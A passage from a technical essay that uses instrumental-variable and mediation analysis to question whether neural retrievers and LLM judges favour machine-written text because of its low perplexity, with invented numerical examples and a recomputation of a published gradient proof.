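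Suppose human documents have an average perplexity of 2.0 and an average score of 70, and their rewrites have averages of 1.6 and 71. The first stage predicts 2.0 for every human document and 1.6 for every rewrite. The second stage therefore has only two values on its horizontal axis, and the best line passes through the average score at each of them. Its slope is (71 − 70)/(1.6 − 2.0), or −2.5. In general, with one instrument that has two values, and an intercept in both stages,

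β₂ = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

This is the same division as in the cigarette tax example. Wang and colleagues do not present their coefficient this way, but the division follows from their equations once an intercept is added. The numerator is source bias, measured in average scores instead of ranks. Dividing by the denominator gives the bias per unit of perplexity.

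The coefficient depends only on the averages for the human documents and the rewrites, so shuffling the perplexity values within each group would not change it. We therefore can't use it to tell whether the documents whose perplexity fell most also gained most in score. Comparing individual pairs, as Xion and Nejdl do, comes closer to testing this.

The published figures also show the effect of the denominator, the perplexity gap. Wang and colleagues separately report coefficients for rewrites made at temperatures from 0 to 0.6. On TREC-COVID, the coefficients in the main results are about 40% larger in magnitude than those at temperature 0 for BERT (−1.69 against −1.21), RoBERTa (+2.42 against +1.73), TAS-B (−0.48 against −0.34) and coCondenser (−0.32 against −0.23). Dividing unchanged score gaps by a smaller perplexity gap would produce this pattern. But if perplexity raised or lowered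 scores at a fixed rate, a smaller perplexity gap would come with a smaller score gap, and the coefficients would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues take the similar coefficients across temperatures as a sign of robustness. They report that β₂ varied by less than 20%, about as much as random sampling would explain. But any property that differs between the sources by a steady amount across temperatures would also have a steady coefficient, whether or not it affected the score.

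### The same calculation with length

The same calculation can be run on any feature whose average differs between human and machine-written documents, such as length. Human documents in NQ320K average about 200 words and their machine rewrites about 174. If we keep the invented score gap of one point and use length as the treatment, the coefficient is 1/(174 − 200), or about −0.04 points per word. This would seem to mean that adding 26 words to a document lowers its score by one point.

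The p-value hardly helps to choose between the two explanations. Predicted perplexity and predicted length each have one value for human documents and another for rewrites, so an ordinary regression of the score on either gives the same p-value as a simple test of the difference in average scores. The full two-stage method adjusts the standard errors, which changes the p-values somewhat, but both still depend on that difference.

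We can make a rough version of this comparison from published figures. Multiplying BERT's coefficient at temperature 0 by the perplexity gap recovers the score gap. The lengths come from *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs human documents with Llama-2 rewrites in 16 datasets. They are averages over whole collections, so they may differ from the averages for the relevant documents alone.

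| Collection | Score gap for BERT | Perplexity gap | Points per unit of perplexity | Length gap in words | Points per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | 3.4 | −0.44 | −7.80 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.5 | −0.41 | −1.21 | −31.7 | −0.016 |
| SCIDOCS | 0.9 | −0.41 | −2.29 | −7.9 | −0.12 |

The numbers in the last column differ by a factor of about 70, but they would be similar if length had the same effect everywhere. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation of BERT's preference. Perplexity is a better one, but its numbers still differ by a factor of about six, which is large for an effect that should be constant.

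### Does source qualify as an instrument?

An instrument must shift the treatment, be independent of the confounders, and affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction). Sheth and colleagues point out that data can confirm only the first condition. Researchers have to defend the other two with knowledge of the subject.

Source clearly shifts perplexity, by about 0.4 in all three collections.

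Wang and colleagues address confounding by arguing that source is independent of document semantics, because a language model can rewrite a human document on any subject. Their data supports this well because it pairs each human document with its own rewrite, so both sources have the same subjects and queries. This independence would not hold on the open web.

The balance depends on the rewrites keeping the content of the originals. Dai and colleagues checked this in *Cocktail* by comparing embeddings, and found that a document was much more similar to its own rewrite than to a randomly chosen one. This test is easy to pass because a random rewrite is usually about something else. A rewrite could lose the one detail needed to answer a query and still be far closer to its original than to any other document.

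Wang and colleagues used an instrument because rewrites at different temperatures may differ slightly in meaning. But the instrument compares human originals with rewrites, which probably differ more in meaning than two rewrites of the same original do. If the language model leaves out a detail or makes a vague sentence more explicit, source affects the score through content. The instrument removes differences in subject between documents, but not the changes in meaning that rewriting introduces. Wang and colleagues accept in their limitations section that these changes need more careful checks.

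### The exclusion restriction

Wang and colleagues defend the exclusion restriction, that source affects the score only through perplexity, by pointing to their causal graph, where the only arrow from source leads to perplexity. But the graph assumes this restriction, so it cannot be evidence for it. The temperature experiment supports an arrow from perplexity to the score but does not rule out other paths from source to the score.

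Researchers have abandoned instruments for this reason before. Economists once used rainfall to estimate how a country's economy affects civil conflict, reasoning that rain changes harvests and incomes. Sheth and colleagues recount that critics later found rain could also be linked to conflict in other ways. There was no sign of these other links in the original data.

Rewriting changes much more than perplexity. In *Cocktail*, it shortened the average TREC-COVID document from 197.6 words to 165.9, and Dai and colleagues found a noticeable difference in vocabulary between originals and rewrites. Huang and colleagues found rarer words in machine text. Retrievers respond to some of these properties, as Fayyaz and colleagues showed for brevity and literal matches with the query. Rewriting could also raise a passage's score by making it read more like a self-contained summary of a mainstream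 topic, which the relevance prior described by Valentini and colleagues favours.

Suppose the score depends on perplexity with a slope b and on length with a slope c. The instrument then gives

β₂ = b + c × (length gap / perplexity gap)

For TREC-COVID, the fraction is −31.7/−0.41, or about 77 words per unit of perplexity. If perplexity had no effect and each extra word lowered BERT's score by 0.016 points, the estimate would be about −1.2, nearly the same as the published value at temperature 0.

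Other routes can push the estimate in the opposite direction. If the language model replaces words that appear in the query, the rewrites score lower for a reason unrelated to their predictability. The estimate then understates the effect of perplexity and may become positive. So it isn't safe to treat the published coefficients as an upper limit.

Comparing the scores of human and machine documents with the same perplexity is not a valid test of the restriction that source affects score only through perplexity. Perplexity is a collider in this graph, so the two matched groups would differ in subject, and their average scores could differ even if the restriction held. Sheth and colleagues give the same warning about unobserved confounders in general.

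One could count the effects of length, word choice and sentence structure as effects of perplexity, because these features determine how predictable a text is. The coefficient is then the combined effect of everything that rewriting changes, divided by the change in perplexity. This definition is reasonable for describing machine rewriting, but it doesn't support the broader claim that retrievers overrate low-perplexity documents. A human text can be predictable without having the other features of a Llama-2 rewrite, and we could not infer from the coefficient how a retriever treats it.

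### Why TREC-COVID rankings favour machine text

The positive coefficients on TREC-COVID seem to contradict the retrievers' rankings. The rewrites have lower perplexity, so a positive coefficient means that they scored lower than the originals on average, by about 0.7 points for RoBERTa at temperature 0. Yet RoBERTa and ANCE both strongly favour machine text in their rankings. Wang and colleagues report a Relative Δ over the top three results of −48.1 for RoBERTa and −33.6 for ANCE, and *Cocktail* reports −64.5 and −58.8 at the top rank. Huang and colleagues, using their own measure, also found that ANCE significantly favours machine text on this collection.

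Chance may be part of the answer, since neither coefficient is significant. RoBERTa's p-value of 0.08 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 5.1, which includes zero. But the interval excludes values near the −28.15 found on DL19, so a strong preference in the rankings still needs an explanation.

A more general reason is that the regression averages over all relevant documents, while the ranking measures depend only on the top of the list. In *Cocktail*, a TREC-COVID query has 430 relevant documents on average, and hardly any of them can reach the top three. This invented example has four documents and their rewrites, all relevant to one query.

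| | Score of human original | Score of machine rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 79 | 83 |
| Document B | 77 | 81 |
| Document C | 62 | 58 |
| Document D | 60 | 54 |
| Average | 69.5 | 69.0 |

The rewrites score 0.5 points lower on average. With a perplexity gap of −0.4, the coefficient is −0.5/−0.4, or +1.25. But the two highest-scoring texts are rewrites, and Relative Δ over the top three is −106%. Rewriting raised the scores of the two strongest documents and lowered those of the other two, and only the strongest documents affect the top of the ranking.

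A regression on all pairs also gives more weight to queries with many relevant documents, whereas NDCG counts every query equally. A few queries with unusually large score gaps could therefore change the coefficient without changing NDCG much.

The same kind of mismatch appears for Contriever on DL19, where each query has about 95 relevant passages. Its coefficient is not significant, but its Relative Δ is −21.9. The two measures agree better on SCIDOCS, which has fewer than five relevant documents per query. RoBERTa has the only significant coefficient there and a Relative Δ of −30.9, while the other five retrievers have values between −1.6 and −7.0.

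These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the perplexity hypothesis. If lower perplexity raised every document's score at the same rate, the average score of the TREC-COVID rewrites would rise along with their ranks. Rewriting may have lowered the average in some other way, such as by removing technical terms that the queries contain. Or the effect of perplexity may differ between documents, so a single slope cannot describe it. To study the rankings directly, researchers could use a different outcome, such as whether a document reaches the top three. The instrument would work the same way and would still need the exclusion restriction.

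### Using several instruments

Researchers with only one instrument cannot tell from the data whether there is a second route from source to score. If they have several, they can estimate the effect from each one and use an over-identification test to check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Sheth and colleagues propose a similar check for instruments suggested by language models. They use the consistency of the resulting estimates as indirect evidence of validity when nobody knows which instruments are valid.

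For source bias, each rewriting method could serve as an instrument. The invented figures below give the average change from the human originals to the rewrites.

| Rewriter | Change in perplexity | Change in length | Change in score | Estimated effect of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −25 words | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 words | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | −12.5 words | +0.5 | −2.5 |

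If perplexity were the only route and had a constant effect, A and B would give the same estimate. They don't, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. If length is the only other route, we can use both rewriters to separate the two effects. B changes only perplexity, so the effect of perplexity is 0.2/−0.4, or −0.5 points per unit. Perplexity then accounts for 0.2 of A's one-point gain. The other 0.8 points come from removing 25 words, or 0.032 points per word. Separating more routes requires at least one instrument per route, and the instruments must change the properties in different proportions.

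A and C both give an estimate of −2.5, although the true effect is −0.5. Both shorten the text in proportion to the fall in perplexity, so their estimates have the same error. An over-identification test cannot detect a flaw that all the instruments share. Rewrites by several chatbots would probably have this problem, because chatbots tend to edit in similar ways. Adding rewrites that keep the length fixed, or that keep all names and technical terms, would make the test more informative.

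The existing results allow an informal version of the test. The perplexity gap is similar in all three collections, so if the effect of perplexity were constant, each retriever's coefficients should be similar across them. RoBERTa's coefficient is −28.15 on DL19 and +2.42 on TREC-COVID. Judging by their p-values, the difference is about seven standard errors, too large to be chance. Either rewriting affects the score through different paths in the two collections, or the effect of perplexity depends on the kind of text.

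Wang and colleagues' data also allow a test with several rewriters, since they had Llama-2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral rewrite the SciFact collection. Over the top three results, coCondenser favoured the Llama-2 rewrites over the originals (Relative Δ of −13.0) but favoured the originals over GPT-4's rewrites (Relative Δ of +5.0). If GPT-4's rewrites also have lower perplexity than the originals, and the average scores follow the rankings, the coefficients for the two rewriters would have opposite signs. Estimating β₂ separately for each rewriter would show whether they do. Wang and colleagues instead estimated it from Llama-2 rewrites of DL19 and used that value to correct the scores of all four SciFact sets.

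### Allowing for other routes

Even with one instrument, researchers can ask how large the other routes would have to be to change the conclusion. If these routes account for a share s of the score gap, the effect of perplexity is

effect = (1 − s) × β₂

We can use the p-values to apply this to the published coefficients. For coCondenser on DL19, a coefficient of −0.69 with a p-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.32 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.31 to −0.07. If other routes accounted for a tenth of the score gap, the interval would include zero. RoBERTa's result on the same collection is much more robust, since other routes would have to account for about 70% of the gap before its interval included zero. If the share were one third for every coefficient, six of the ten significant coefficients would no longer be significant.

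These calculations hold the standard errors fixed and include only routes that favour machine text. If other consequences of rewriting lower the scores of machine documents, s is negative and the true effect is stronger than the published one.

To use such a bound, researchers need some idea of a realistic share, which they can get from experiments that change one property at a time. For example, they could lengthen the machine-written passages, as Huang and colleagues did, and measure how much the average score gap changes. That change would indicate how much of the gap comes from length, provided the added words do not also change the content or the perplexity.

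## Mediator: whether the effect of machine rewriting runs through perplexity

The instrument credits perplexity with the whole score gap between human documents and their machine rewrites. Mediation analysis treats machine rewriting as the cause and asks how much of its effect on the score passes through each property that it changes:

source → perplexity → score

source → length → score

source → word rarity → score

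Perplexity is the proposed mediator here. Length, word rarity and other features of style are its rivals.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let Y(s, m) be the score a document would get if its source were s (0 for human, 1 for machine) and its perplexity were m. Let M(0) be the perplexity of the human original and M(1) the perplexity of its rewrite. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, explain how to split the effect of a treatment into two parts:

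total effect = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

natural direct effect = E[ Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

natural indirect effect = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) ]

The direct effect is the change in score that rewriting would cause if perplexity stayed at the original text's level. It covers every route that bypasses perplexity, including length. The indirect effect is the further change in score when perplexity moves to the rewrite's level. The two add up to the total effect.

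In an invented example, an original text has a perplexity of 8 and a score of 70, and its rewrite has a perplexity of 5 and a score of 73. The other two scores in the table are for hypothetical texts.

| Wording | Score at perplexity 8 | Score at perplexity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 70.5 |
| Machine | 72 | 73 |

The total effect is 3 points. If we change the rest of the wording first and perplexity second, the direct effect is 72 − 70 = 2 and the indirect effect is 73 − 72 = 1. If we change perplexity first, the indirect effect is 0.5 and the direct effect is 2.5. The results differ because perplexity has a larger effect in the machine wording than in the human wording. Nguyen and colleagues recommend changing perplexity second when the question is whether a mediated effect exists at all, as it is here.

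An instrumental-variable analysis requires the exclusion restriction, Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every document and every m. Under this restriction the direct effect is zero and the whole effect is indirect, which fixes in advance the split that a mediation analysis is meant to estimate. In the example, the instrumental-variable estimate would be 3 points divided by −3 units of perplexity, or −1 point per unit, although perplexity accounts for only one of the three points.

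Some paths from source to score are legitimate. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as the effect of a sensitive feature along disallowed paths. For example, an applicant's gender is allowed to affect a hiring decision through characteristics that matter for the job, but not directly. Similarly, a rewrite may deserve a higher score if it states the answer to a query more explicitly than the original.

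### The assumptions behind the split

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions that let researchers estimate natural effects from data. Three rule out confounding between treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, and mediator and outcome. The fourth, cross-world independence, concerns outcomes and mediator values from different hypothetical situations.

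Pairing each original with its rewrite satisfies the two assumptions about the treatment, because the same documents appear under both sources. Researchers can also score both versions with a retriever, so they know the total effect and both perplexities for every pair. The only missing quantity is Y(1, M(0)), the score of the rewrite at its original's perplexity.

One way to estimate it is to look at other documents. Nabi and Shpitser give the standard formula for the direct effect, which in this case becomes

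direct effect = Σ [ E(score | machine, m, c) − E(score | human, m, c) ] × P(m | human, c) × P(c)

The sum runs over perplexity levels m and background variables c, such as the document's subject. The formula compares machine and human documents with the same perplexity and background, and weights each comparison by how common that perplexity is among human documents. It is correct only if c includes everything that affects both perplexity and the score.

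Word rarity makes this hard. It affects both perplexity and the score, so c should include it, but rewriting also changes it. According to *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017), the treatment must not affect the variables in c unless researchers make further assumptions. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that confounders affected by the treatment violate cross-world independence even when researchers have measured them, which limits the practical use of natural effects. It instead derives a range of possible values for these effects, including when two mediators occur in sequence, such as word rarity followed by perplexity.

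Cross-world independence would mean that, among documents with the same background, the original's perplexity does not help predict how the rewrite would score at any given perplexity. This is doubtful for text, because an original full of unusual names has high perplexity and its rewrite keeps many of those names, which affect the rewrite's score. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that randomisation cannot guarantee the assumption and that no data can refute it.

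Researchers who study text can try to avoid this untestable assumption by writing the missing document. They know the original's perplexity, so they can edit the machine rewrite until its perplexity matches and then score it. The split between direct and indirect effects would then depend on which edit they chose.

Matching the two groups is less demanding than matching individual pairs. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) explains that cross-world independence is unnecessary if each unit's own mediator value is replaced by a random draw from comparable units. This would mean giving rewrites the same distribution of perplexities as human documents on the same subject. Confounding between perplexity and the score would still be a problem.

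### Counting agreement within pairs

Xion and Nejdl's agreement test measures how often the retriever gives the higher score to the text in a pair that its own encoder finds more predictable. It does not estimate either effect. For Contriever on SciFact, this happened in 42.2% of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after it. The rates were also near or below 50% with the E5 retriever and the NQ320K collection.

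The strictest version of the perplexity hypothesis is that rewriting affects a retriever's score only through perplexity, and that lower perplexity always raises the score. Because the score contains no random noise, the more predictable text would then score higher 100% of the time. Rates below 50% rule this out for perplexity as the retriever's own encoder measures it. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity with the original BERT, so a direct test of their claim would repeat the count with that model.

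A weaker version is harder to exclude. Suppose predictability adds one point to the more predictable text's score, while the other consequences of rewriting move the score gap up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The more predictable text would then score higher 54% of the time. SciFact has 300 test queries, and with about 300 pairs the 95% margin of error is nearly six percentage points, so the test could easily miss such an effect. The interval around 46.1% runs from about 40% to 52%, which includes chance. The 42.2% is clearly below chance, but that version of Contriever favours human text on SciFact, so it will tend to favour the less predictable text in each pair.

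The agreement expected by chance is also not exactly 50%, because it depends on how often the machine version has lower perplexity and how often it scores higher. If it had lower perplexity in 80% of pairs and a higher score in 55%, and the two were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 53%. The 46.1% is for a version of Contriever that favours machine text in its rankings, so it is lower than we would expect even if perplexity and score were unrelated. Perhaps the machine version does not have lower perplexity under the retriever's encoder in most pairs, or perhaps the machine versions that score higher are often those with higher perplexity. Reporting how often the machine version had lower perplexity would help to distinguish these explanations.

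Agreement does not measure mediation. If retrievers scored texts only on brevity, and rewrites were both shorter and more predictable, agreement would be high even though perplexity had no effect on scores. If low perplexity raised scores but rewriting also removed words that match the query, the two effects could cancel and leave agreement near 50%. The result is good evidence that perplexity is not the main route, but it does not show that the indirect effect is zero.

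### Small correlations in a very large sample

Huang and colleagues interpret their correlations as more favourable to the perplexity explanation. All five correlations between perplexity and score are weak, but they are statistically significant and negative, as the hypothesis predicts. However, significance means little in a sample of 57.6 million pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.00013, so even a correlation of 0.001 would be significant.

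We can roughly estimate the indirect effect by combining the correlations with another of their results. On MS MARCO, the average perplexity of machine passages is 0.274 standard deviations below that of human ones. For ANCE, which has the strongest correlation, a drop of one standard deviation in perplexity goes with a rise of 0.033 standard deviations in the score. Multiplying the two gives an estimated indirect effect of 0.009 standard deviations. If the scores for a query had a standard deviation of 5 points, lower perplexity would add less than 0.05 points to the score of a typical rewrite.

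This product of two regression coefficients is the traditional estimate of an indirect effect, and it requires strong assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues list them: no unmeasured confounding, a linear effect of the mediator that is the same for both sources, and effects that are either constant or independent of each other across cases. The first is the least plausible here, because the pairs differ in content as well as in perplexity. A few garbled passages with very high perplexities can also weaken a correlation that would be stronger on a logarithmic scale. The true indirect effect could therefore be larger than 0.009 or have the opposite sign.

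The same calculation gives even less support to word rarity, which Huang and colleagues measured as the median inverse document frequency (IDF) of each passage's words. A word's IDF is the logarithm of the number of passages in a collection divided by the number that contain the word, plus one. Machine passages were 0.145 standard deviations higher on this measure, and its correlations with the score were between 0.003 and 0.012, so the largest product is under 0.002. However, a median may hide the effect of the few words that matter for a query, such as the name of a drug.

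Like Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues argue that small shifts can still change a ranking when scores are close, as those of a document and its own rewrite usually are. But Xion and Nejdl counted the outcomes of these same comparisons and found no advantage for the more predictable text. The two studies measured perplexity differently, since Huang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct rather than the retriever's own encoder. Both results could be right if retrievers respond slightly to the kind of predictability that a large chatbot model captures.

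### Reversing the length advantage

Huang and colleagues came closer to a mediation test when they lengthened the machine passages. The Llama-2 rewrites in their main comparison ranged from 19% shorter to 1% longer than the human passages, depending on the collection. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write new versions with the same meaning, and these were 3% to 45% longer than the human passages. If length explained the whole preference for machine text, reversing the difference in length should reverse the preference.

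Their results, averaged over 14 datasets, give the following values of ΔNDSR@5. A negative value means machine text holds more of the top five places.

| Retriever | Llama-2 rewrites | Longer Qwen rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.069 |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.043 |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.035 |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.050 |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.039 |

The preference for machine text remained in all five retrievers but fell by more than half on average. With the Llama-2 rewrites, all 70 retriever-dataset combinations favoured machine text, 61 of them significantly. With the longer rewrites, 64 favoured machine text, but only 34 of them significantly, and five significantly favoured human text.

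Length therefore cannot explain the whole preference, but the size of the drop does not measure the indirect effect of length, because the experiment also changed the model that wrote the texts. A separate test on five datasets used rewrites from a different Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, which was not asked for extra length. The average for the five retrievers on those datasets was −0.123 with Llama-2, −0.091 with Qwen3-32B and −0.062 with the longer rewrites. Some of the drop may therefore come from replacing Llama-2. Lengthening a text can also change its perplexity, since later words can be predicted from more context and padding tends to be predictable.

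Some retrievers outside this group responded much more strongly to length. On MS MARCO, the general-purpose embedding model M3E went from a slight preference for human text (+0.053) to a strong one (+0.446) when the machine passages became longer. A study that tests only perplexity may therefore attribute an effect of length to perplexity.

The same design could also test perplexity. Researchers could edit the machine passages until they were less predictable than the human ones, while keeping their length and the words that match the query. If retrievers still ranked the machine passages higher, perplexity could not be the sole explanation, just as Huang and colleagues showed for length.

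### Language models that judge their own answers

A similar dispute concerns language models used as judges, which often rate their own answers too favourably. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour familiar text, meaning text to which they assign low perplexity. This mechanism is more natural in a judge than in a retriever, because a judge generates text by predicting words, and its own answers consist mostly of words to which it assigns high probability.

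Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the idea with judges that decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. On two benchmarks, a program can check the criteria. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with unit tests, and IFEval contains instructions such as using no commas. On the third, HealthBench, which contains medical conversations, the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

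self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5, for example, wrongly passed 38% of its own failed unit tests but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, a ratio of about 20.

For nine judges with public weights, they divided all answers into four groups by the judge's own perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on IFEval (0.89 to 1.03). The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios. In one, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

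Pombal and colleagues conclude that controlling for perplexity does not eliminate self-preference. Their results on LiveCodeBench support this best. On HealthBench there was little self-preference to explain, since the nine judges' separate ratios average about 1.0 before any matching. On IFEval they average about 1.1, and this preference disappears in the low-perplexity group, as the perplexity hypothesis predicts. The study may have combined the judges differently from these simple averages. A group that holds a quarter of all answers also matches perplexity only coarsely, because a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within it.

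Other routes, such as self-recognition, may matter more. When the nine judges had to guess whether they had written an answer, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. Quality is another route, and a legitimate one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had judges compare their own answers with those of other models on tasks with known solutions. For a set of 500 mathematics problems, they examined cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it in 86% of cases.

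### The risk of matching on a mediator

Comparing answers with equal perplexity can also make a judge appear to prefer its own answers when it doesn't. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of failures on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, no matter which model wrote the answer. If half of each model's failures are on easy problems and half on hard ones, the judge passes 20% of both its own failures and other models' failures, so the ratio is 1.

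If we now keep only the answers with low perplexity, all of the judge's own answers stay, because they are all predictable to it, and it still passes 20% of them. Other models' answers are predictable to it mainly when the problem is easy and the solution is standard. If 90% of the other models' remaining answers are for easy problems, the judge passes 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%, of them. The ratio is now 20/12, or 1.67, although the judge treats all models' answers alike.

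This could partly explain the ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Pombal and colleagues checked separately whether self-preference persisted among answers that were about equally hard to judge. It did for GPT-5, though not for every judge at every level of difficulty. Matching answers on both perplexity and problem would address the concern more directly.

Regressing the score on source and perplexity carries the same risk, because perplexity is a collider between source and subject. Paired documents allow a better regression, which uses only the changes within each pair:

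change in score = a + b × (change in perplexity) + remainder

Both texts in each pair have the same subject, so subject can no longer make one source look better than the other. The constant a estimates the direct effect, the expected change in score when rewriting leaves perplexity unchanged. Multiplying the slope b by the average change in perplexity estimates the indirect effect. Suppose rewrites whose perplexity fell by 0.2 gained 2.2 points on average, and those whose perplexity fell by 0.6 gained 2.6 points. Then b is −1 and a is 2. If perplexity fell by 0.4 on average, the direct effect is 2 points and the indirect effect is 0.4 points.

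These estimates would still be wrong if the rewrites whose perplexity fell the most also lost the most words or changed the most in meaning. Researchers can add the change in length to the regression, but changes in meaning are harder to measure.

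## How training creates the shortcut

Experiments on a retriever's scores can reveal a preference for machine rewrites but not where it came from, because the retriever's weights don't change while it scores documents. Wang and colleagues argue that retrievers inherit the preference from pre-training, when the network learns to predict words. Both Huang and colleagues and Xion and Nejdl trace it to fine-tuning, when the network learns from relevance labels.

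### One graph for training, another for scoring

The two accounts disagree about the arrows on the left of this table and agree about those on the right.

| During training | During scoring |
|---|---|
| type of page → document semantics → label | document semantics → score |
| query semantics → label | query semantics → score |
| type of page → wording → label | source → wording → score |
| labelled texts → weights ← pre-training | weights → score |

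An edited encyclopedia article answers more questions than a forum post and also reads more smoothly. Smooth wording therefore correlates with relevance labels even if annotators ignore style. If annotators also prefer passages that are easy to read, wording affects the labels directly. Training a retriever on these labels cannot separate this direct effect from the correlation created by the document's source.

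The model's weights determine how strongly wording affects the score. Because the weights are the same for every document, the scoring graph is the same whether the effect of wording came from pre-training or from labels. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to change the training and see whether the effect changes.

The accounts lead to different predictions about unsupervised retrievers, which are pre-trained but have not seen relevance labels. Wang and colleagues describe source bias as inherent in retrievers built on pre-trained language models, and think these retrievers had learned to use perplexity before machine text became common. If so, unsupervised retrievers should also favour machine rewrites. If labels are the cause, they should have no consistent preference until they are fine-tuned.

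### The gradient theorem

Wang and colleagues support the inheritance account with a theorem about gradients. A gradient lists how fast a loss changes as each number in an embedding changes, and training moves the numbers in the opposite direction. The theorem compares the gradients of two losses for a document of L tokens, each with its own embedding of length 1:

word loss = average over tokens of −log p(correct word)

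retrieval loss = −(average document embedding) · (average query embedding)

The word loss is the logarithm of the document's perplexity, and the retrieval loss is minus its relevance score. To get the probabilities in the word loss, a decoder multiplies each token's embedding by a matrix W, which gives one number per word in the vocabulary, and then rescales these numbers to sum to 1. The theorem states that, for every token l,

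gradient of retrieval loss = K × gradient of word loss, with K = λk / (L(1 − k)) > 0

Here k is the sum of the decoder's numbers for that token before rescaling. If the theorem holds, any small change to an embedding that makes the text more predictable also raises the document's score. It has three conditions:

1. The average embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction, so that one is λ times the other.
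2. W is semi-orthogonal, meaning that W multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix.
3. Fine-tuning leaves the decoder an exact inverse of the encoder, so it turns every embedding back into the original word.

Wang and colleagues derive two corollaries. The first is that if a human document and its machine rewrite are both relevant to a query, and the rewrite has a lower word loss at every token, the rewrite gets the higher score. To derive this, they treat the difference between the two texts as a small change, although a rewrite can replace whole sentences.

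The second corollary is that, of two retrievers built on the same language model, the one that predicts words better should also rank better. To test this, the researchers attached the original word-predicting layer to six retrievers and measured the perplexity of the documents. Retrievers with lower perplexity tended to have higher NDCG@3, with Contriever as the exception. They conclude that better retrievers will also have stronger source bias. But six retrievers is a small sample, and a more careful training procedure could improve both word prediction and ranking without either affecting the other.

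### Recomputing the proof

The printed proof contains two sign errors that cancel. The first is in the gradient of the word loss. If the decoder uses a softmax, which exponentiates its inputs before rescaling them, this gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, multiplied by the transpose of W and divided by L. The proof puts a minus sign in front of this expression.

The second error is the claim that k is below 1. The decoder's numbers are positive, and under the second condition their squares sum to 1, so their sum, k, lies between 1 and the square root of the vocabulary size. For example, if the vocabulary has two words and W is the identity matrix, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and k is 1.4. Correcting both errors gives K = λk/(L(k − 1)), which is positive when k is above 1.

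This does not establish the theorem, because the proof also uses the wrong gradient. To simplify the algebra, Wang and colleagues replace the softmax with a linear rescaling that divides each number by the sum, but they keep the softmax's gradient. Under linear rescaling, doubling an embedding doubles every number and their sum, so the probabilities stay the same. The true gradient of the word loss is therefore perpendicular to the token's embedding. The gradient of the retrieval loss points directly away from the document's average embedding. The two gradients can be proportional at every token only if the average embedding is perpendicular to all the token embeddings, which is impossible unless the average is zero.

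In the two-word example, suppose the document is a single token and the second word is correct. The gradient of the word loss is (0.71, −0.54), and the gradient of the retrieval loss is −λ × (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying one gradient by a positive K cannot produce the other, because their first entries have opposite signs.

The third condition causes a separate problem. If the decoder recovers every word exactly, it gives each correct word a probability of 1. Every document then has zero word loss and a perplexity of 1, whoever wrote it, so a rewrite cannot have lower perplexity than its original. The condition also forces k to equal 1, which makes the denominator of K zero. An approximately correct decoder would let perplexity vary, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

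The theorem also assumes that the encoder sees every word the decoder has to reproduce, so its word loss measures how well the network copies a text. Real pre-training hides words and measures how well the network guesses them.

There is also little evidence for the second condition. Wang and colleagues could not check it directly because BERT's decoder has two layers instead of one matrix, so they multiplied the layers into a single matrix W, ignoring the step between them. They report that the Frobenius norm of W times its transpose is about 50 times that of the product's diagonal, and take this to mean that the diagonal dominates. The two norms would be equal for a semi-orthogonal matrix, so the printed figure counts against the condition.

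The theorem as printed therefore gives no reason to expect predictable text to score higher. The two gradients could still be correlated in real retrievers, which researchers could check by computing both on real documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only retrievers that average their token embeddings, not those that use a single summary token or a model that processes text from left to right.

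Their retrieval loss also leaves out the negatives. Retrievers minimise a contrastive loss, which depends on the score gaps between positives and negatives. Raising the score of all fluent text equally would not lower this loss if the positives and negatives were equally fluent.

### Training the same retriever on different data

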